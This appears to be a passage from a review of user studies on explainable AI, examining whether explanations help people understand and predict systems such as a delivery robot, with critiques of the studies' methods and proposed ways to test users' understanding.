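People may rate a demanding explanation as poor even while they learn from it, so ratings would fall as workload and accuracy rise. Lee and colleagues' uncluttered demonstrations fit this pattern in part. People reported more effort with them and got more of the hard questions right, but did not rate them as less informative. Ratings might also drop because users correctly notice that the robot is more complicated than they thought. To separate these two causes, researchers could present the same information in an easy and a hard format and ask about the explanation and the robot separately. Singh and colleagues' images raised accuracy while lowering workload, so learning does not have to be tiring.

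In the second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 102 people judged the meals' fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. The explanations were again photographs for half the meals and ingredient lists for the other half. The AI was right 75% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% of the time with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). Yet they felt they understood both versions about equally well, and 63% preferred the version with lists and 65% trusted it more.

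People in the first experiment had found the lists more demanding, so if effort simply lowered ratings, we would expect the opposite preference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people avoided the effort by accepting the recommendation without studying the list. They also suggest that an AI may seem more competent when its explanation appears to need thought. They did not measure mental demand in this experiment, so both ideas remain guesses. A small follow-up offers some support for the first. When 11 people did the same task while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations, eight preferred the photographs.

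Explanations in general raised both measures in this experiment compared with recommendations alone. Felt understanding rose from 3.67 to 3.84 out of 5 (p = 0.009) and accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02). The tests treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, though Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even with explanations, participants would have been at least as accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

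### Wrong beliefs that nothing exposes

Users may also keep a wrong belief because nothing they see contradicts it, as with the delivery robot's empty corridor. If missing feedback is the problem, users should grow more confident as they spend more time with the system while their accuracy stays the same, and showing them their mistakes should lower their confidence.

The staff who worked with the hospital robot fit the first half of this prediction. Chromik and colleagues' last two stages are relevant to the second half. Fewer than one in five people lowered their rating after answering the prediction questions without learning the results. After seeing the model's predictions beside their own, 67% of the online group and 45% of the moderated group lowered theirs.

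A low mark might lower anyone's rating, though, whether or not that rating had been too high. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even after getting five of eight questions right, which is far better than guessing. Some of them may have ended up doubting their understanding too much. A second test, with a confidence rating for each answer, would show whether people had become better calibrated or only less confident.

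Feedback also does not guarantee learning. Anderson and colleagues' participants saw the agent's choice after each prediction but got no better at predicting.

### From single answers to whole trips

Like the loan and meal tasks, those in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) involve one answer at a time. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. The students predicted a model's answers before and after seeing explanations. One version of the test used new cases, and the other asked how the model would answer after the researchers altered a case. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so students could not score well by giving the true answer each time.

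Two of five kinds of explanation produced a statistically significant improvement in predictions in at least one test. LIME, which lists the features that counted most in a decision and their weights, improved predictions about incomes by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). Showing the most similar case that the model had learned improved predictions about altered cases by 10 points (p = 0.032). But Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result with p below 0.05.

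Hase and Bansal also combined several explanations into one. Students gave this version some of the highest ratings, 4.5 out of 7 for reviews and 5.1 for incomes, but it had no clear effect on their predictions. Among individual answers, there was no evidence that students were right more often when they rated the explanation more highly. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and the range for incomes was similar. If each step up the scale added 5 points, accuracy would differ by 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, so the results are consistent with either a useful relation or none.

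These results are better evidence about people than about which explanation to build into a robot. If students cannot tell which explanations of a film review will help them, there is no obvious reason they would do better with explanations of a route. But LIME's 11-point gain may not carry over to robots, because a robot's turn determines which corridor it enters, whereas a classifier's answer does not affect its next input. Small errors can therefore add up. A user who predicts each turn correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would predict all ten turns of a trip correctly only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

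Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that tests, like ratings, can mislead. Their first experiment tested how well people predicted the AI's behaviour and found no difference between photographs and lists. In the second, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with photographs. A user who predicts the delivery robot's routes well may still fail to notice when it has made an error and she should stop it. This concern is weaker for tests that take the explanation away first, since Buçinca and colleagues' participants could look at it while they predicted.

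### Asking for a prediction before a rating

A remedy could make users more accurate or reduce their unjustified confidence. Lowering everyone's confidence is easier, but it would harm users who were right.

Researchers could ask users to predict a few routes before rating their understanding, to give them something definite to judge. In Chromik and colleagues' study, this did not lower ratings. The online group's average hardly moved, and the moderated group's rose from 3.95 to 4.10. By contrast, *Beyond Satisfaction* describes users who rated themselves lower after a test. In *How causal information affects decisions*, people rated their confidence after answering questions about diabetes and weight. On the diabetes question, the odds of being right were nearly six times as high for very confident people as for somewhat confident people. Answering may have shown them how much they knew,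 but the study can't confirm this because nobody rated their confidence before answering.

Committing to an answer first may do more for accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues describe work by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to decide for themselves before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. That result does not show that people understood the algorithm better, and none of these studies involved a robot.

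### Showing users their errors

Showing people the right answers lowered their ratings of their own understanding more consistently than the other remedies Chromik and colleagues tried. The researchers did not test participants again, so we don't know whether they also learned from their errors. Most participants (85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group) thought the whole procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, but this is also self-reported.

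The closest evidence on accuracy with a robot comes from Lee and colleagues' 2024 teaching system for simulated robots, which corrected learners' routes and reduced the regret in their test answers. The system also chose further demonstrations to suit each learner, so the corrections may account for only part of the improvement.

The choice of cases would matter a great deal for the delivery robot. One question about a colleague in the corridor and a two-step detour would expose the user's wrong belief, while ten questions about empty corridors would only make the user more confident in it.

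### Asking for a full account of the objective

Designers could ask the user to write down what the robot is trying to do, including when it will take a detour instead of the direct corridor and how long that detour can be. She would probably notice that she couldn't answer the last part.

Writing an account lowered people's ratings of their own understanding in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments and in Chromik and colleagues' moderated group, but had no detectable effect on people who worked alone. Someone filling in a form on the robot's screen between meetings would be more like the people who worked alone. Meyers et al.'s result also suggests that the drop may extend to things the user does understand. Chromik and colleagues tested accuracy only once, after the writing, so their study cannot show whether writing improved it. These experiments concerned devices, natural phenomena and loans,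 so they do not show what would happen if people had to explain a robot's trade-offs.

### Letting users question the system

Interactive explanations let people test a belief instead of waiting for a chance event to contradict it. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2019) in which such explanations improved both felt and measured understanding of a decision-making algorithm. In their own study, every participant could invent a loan request and see the model's prediction change, so the study could not isolate the effect of this tool. Six people thought aloud as they worked. They used the tool to investigate loans that looked odd, and all six realised that the model's features interacted, but they often misjudged how strongly. Some remembered a striking detail, such as a high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, and missed another feature that also mattered.

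The ten students in Mishra and colleagues' study liked being able to question a simulated taxi. But the study included no scored questions, so it cannot show whether questioning the taxi made the students more accurate or less overconfident.

Questioning also depends on the user having a doubt. Someone who is certain that the delivery robot takes the fastest route has no reason to ask about its route. Its screen could instead show her a corridor with someone standing in it and a slightly longer way round, and prompt her to predict which one the robot will take.
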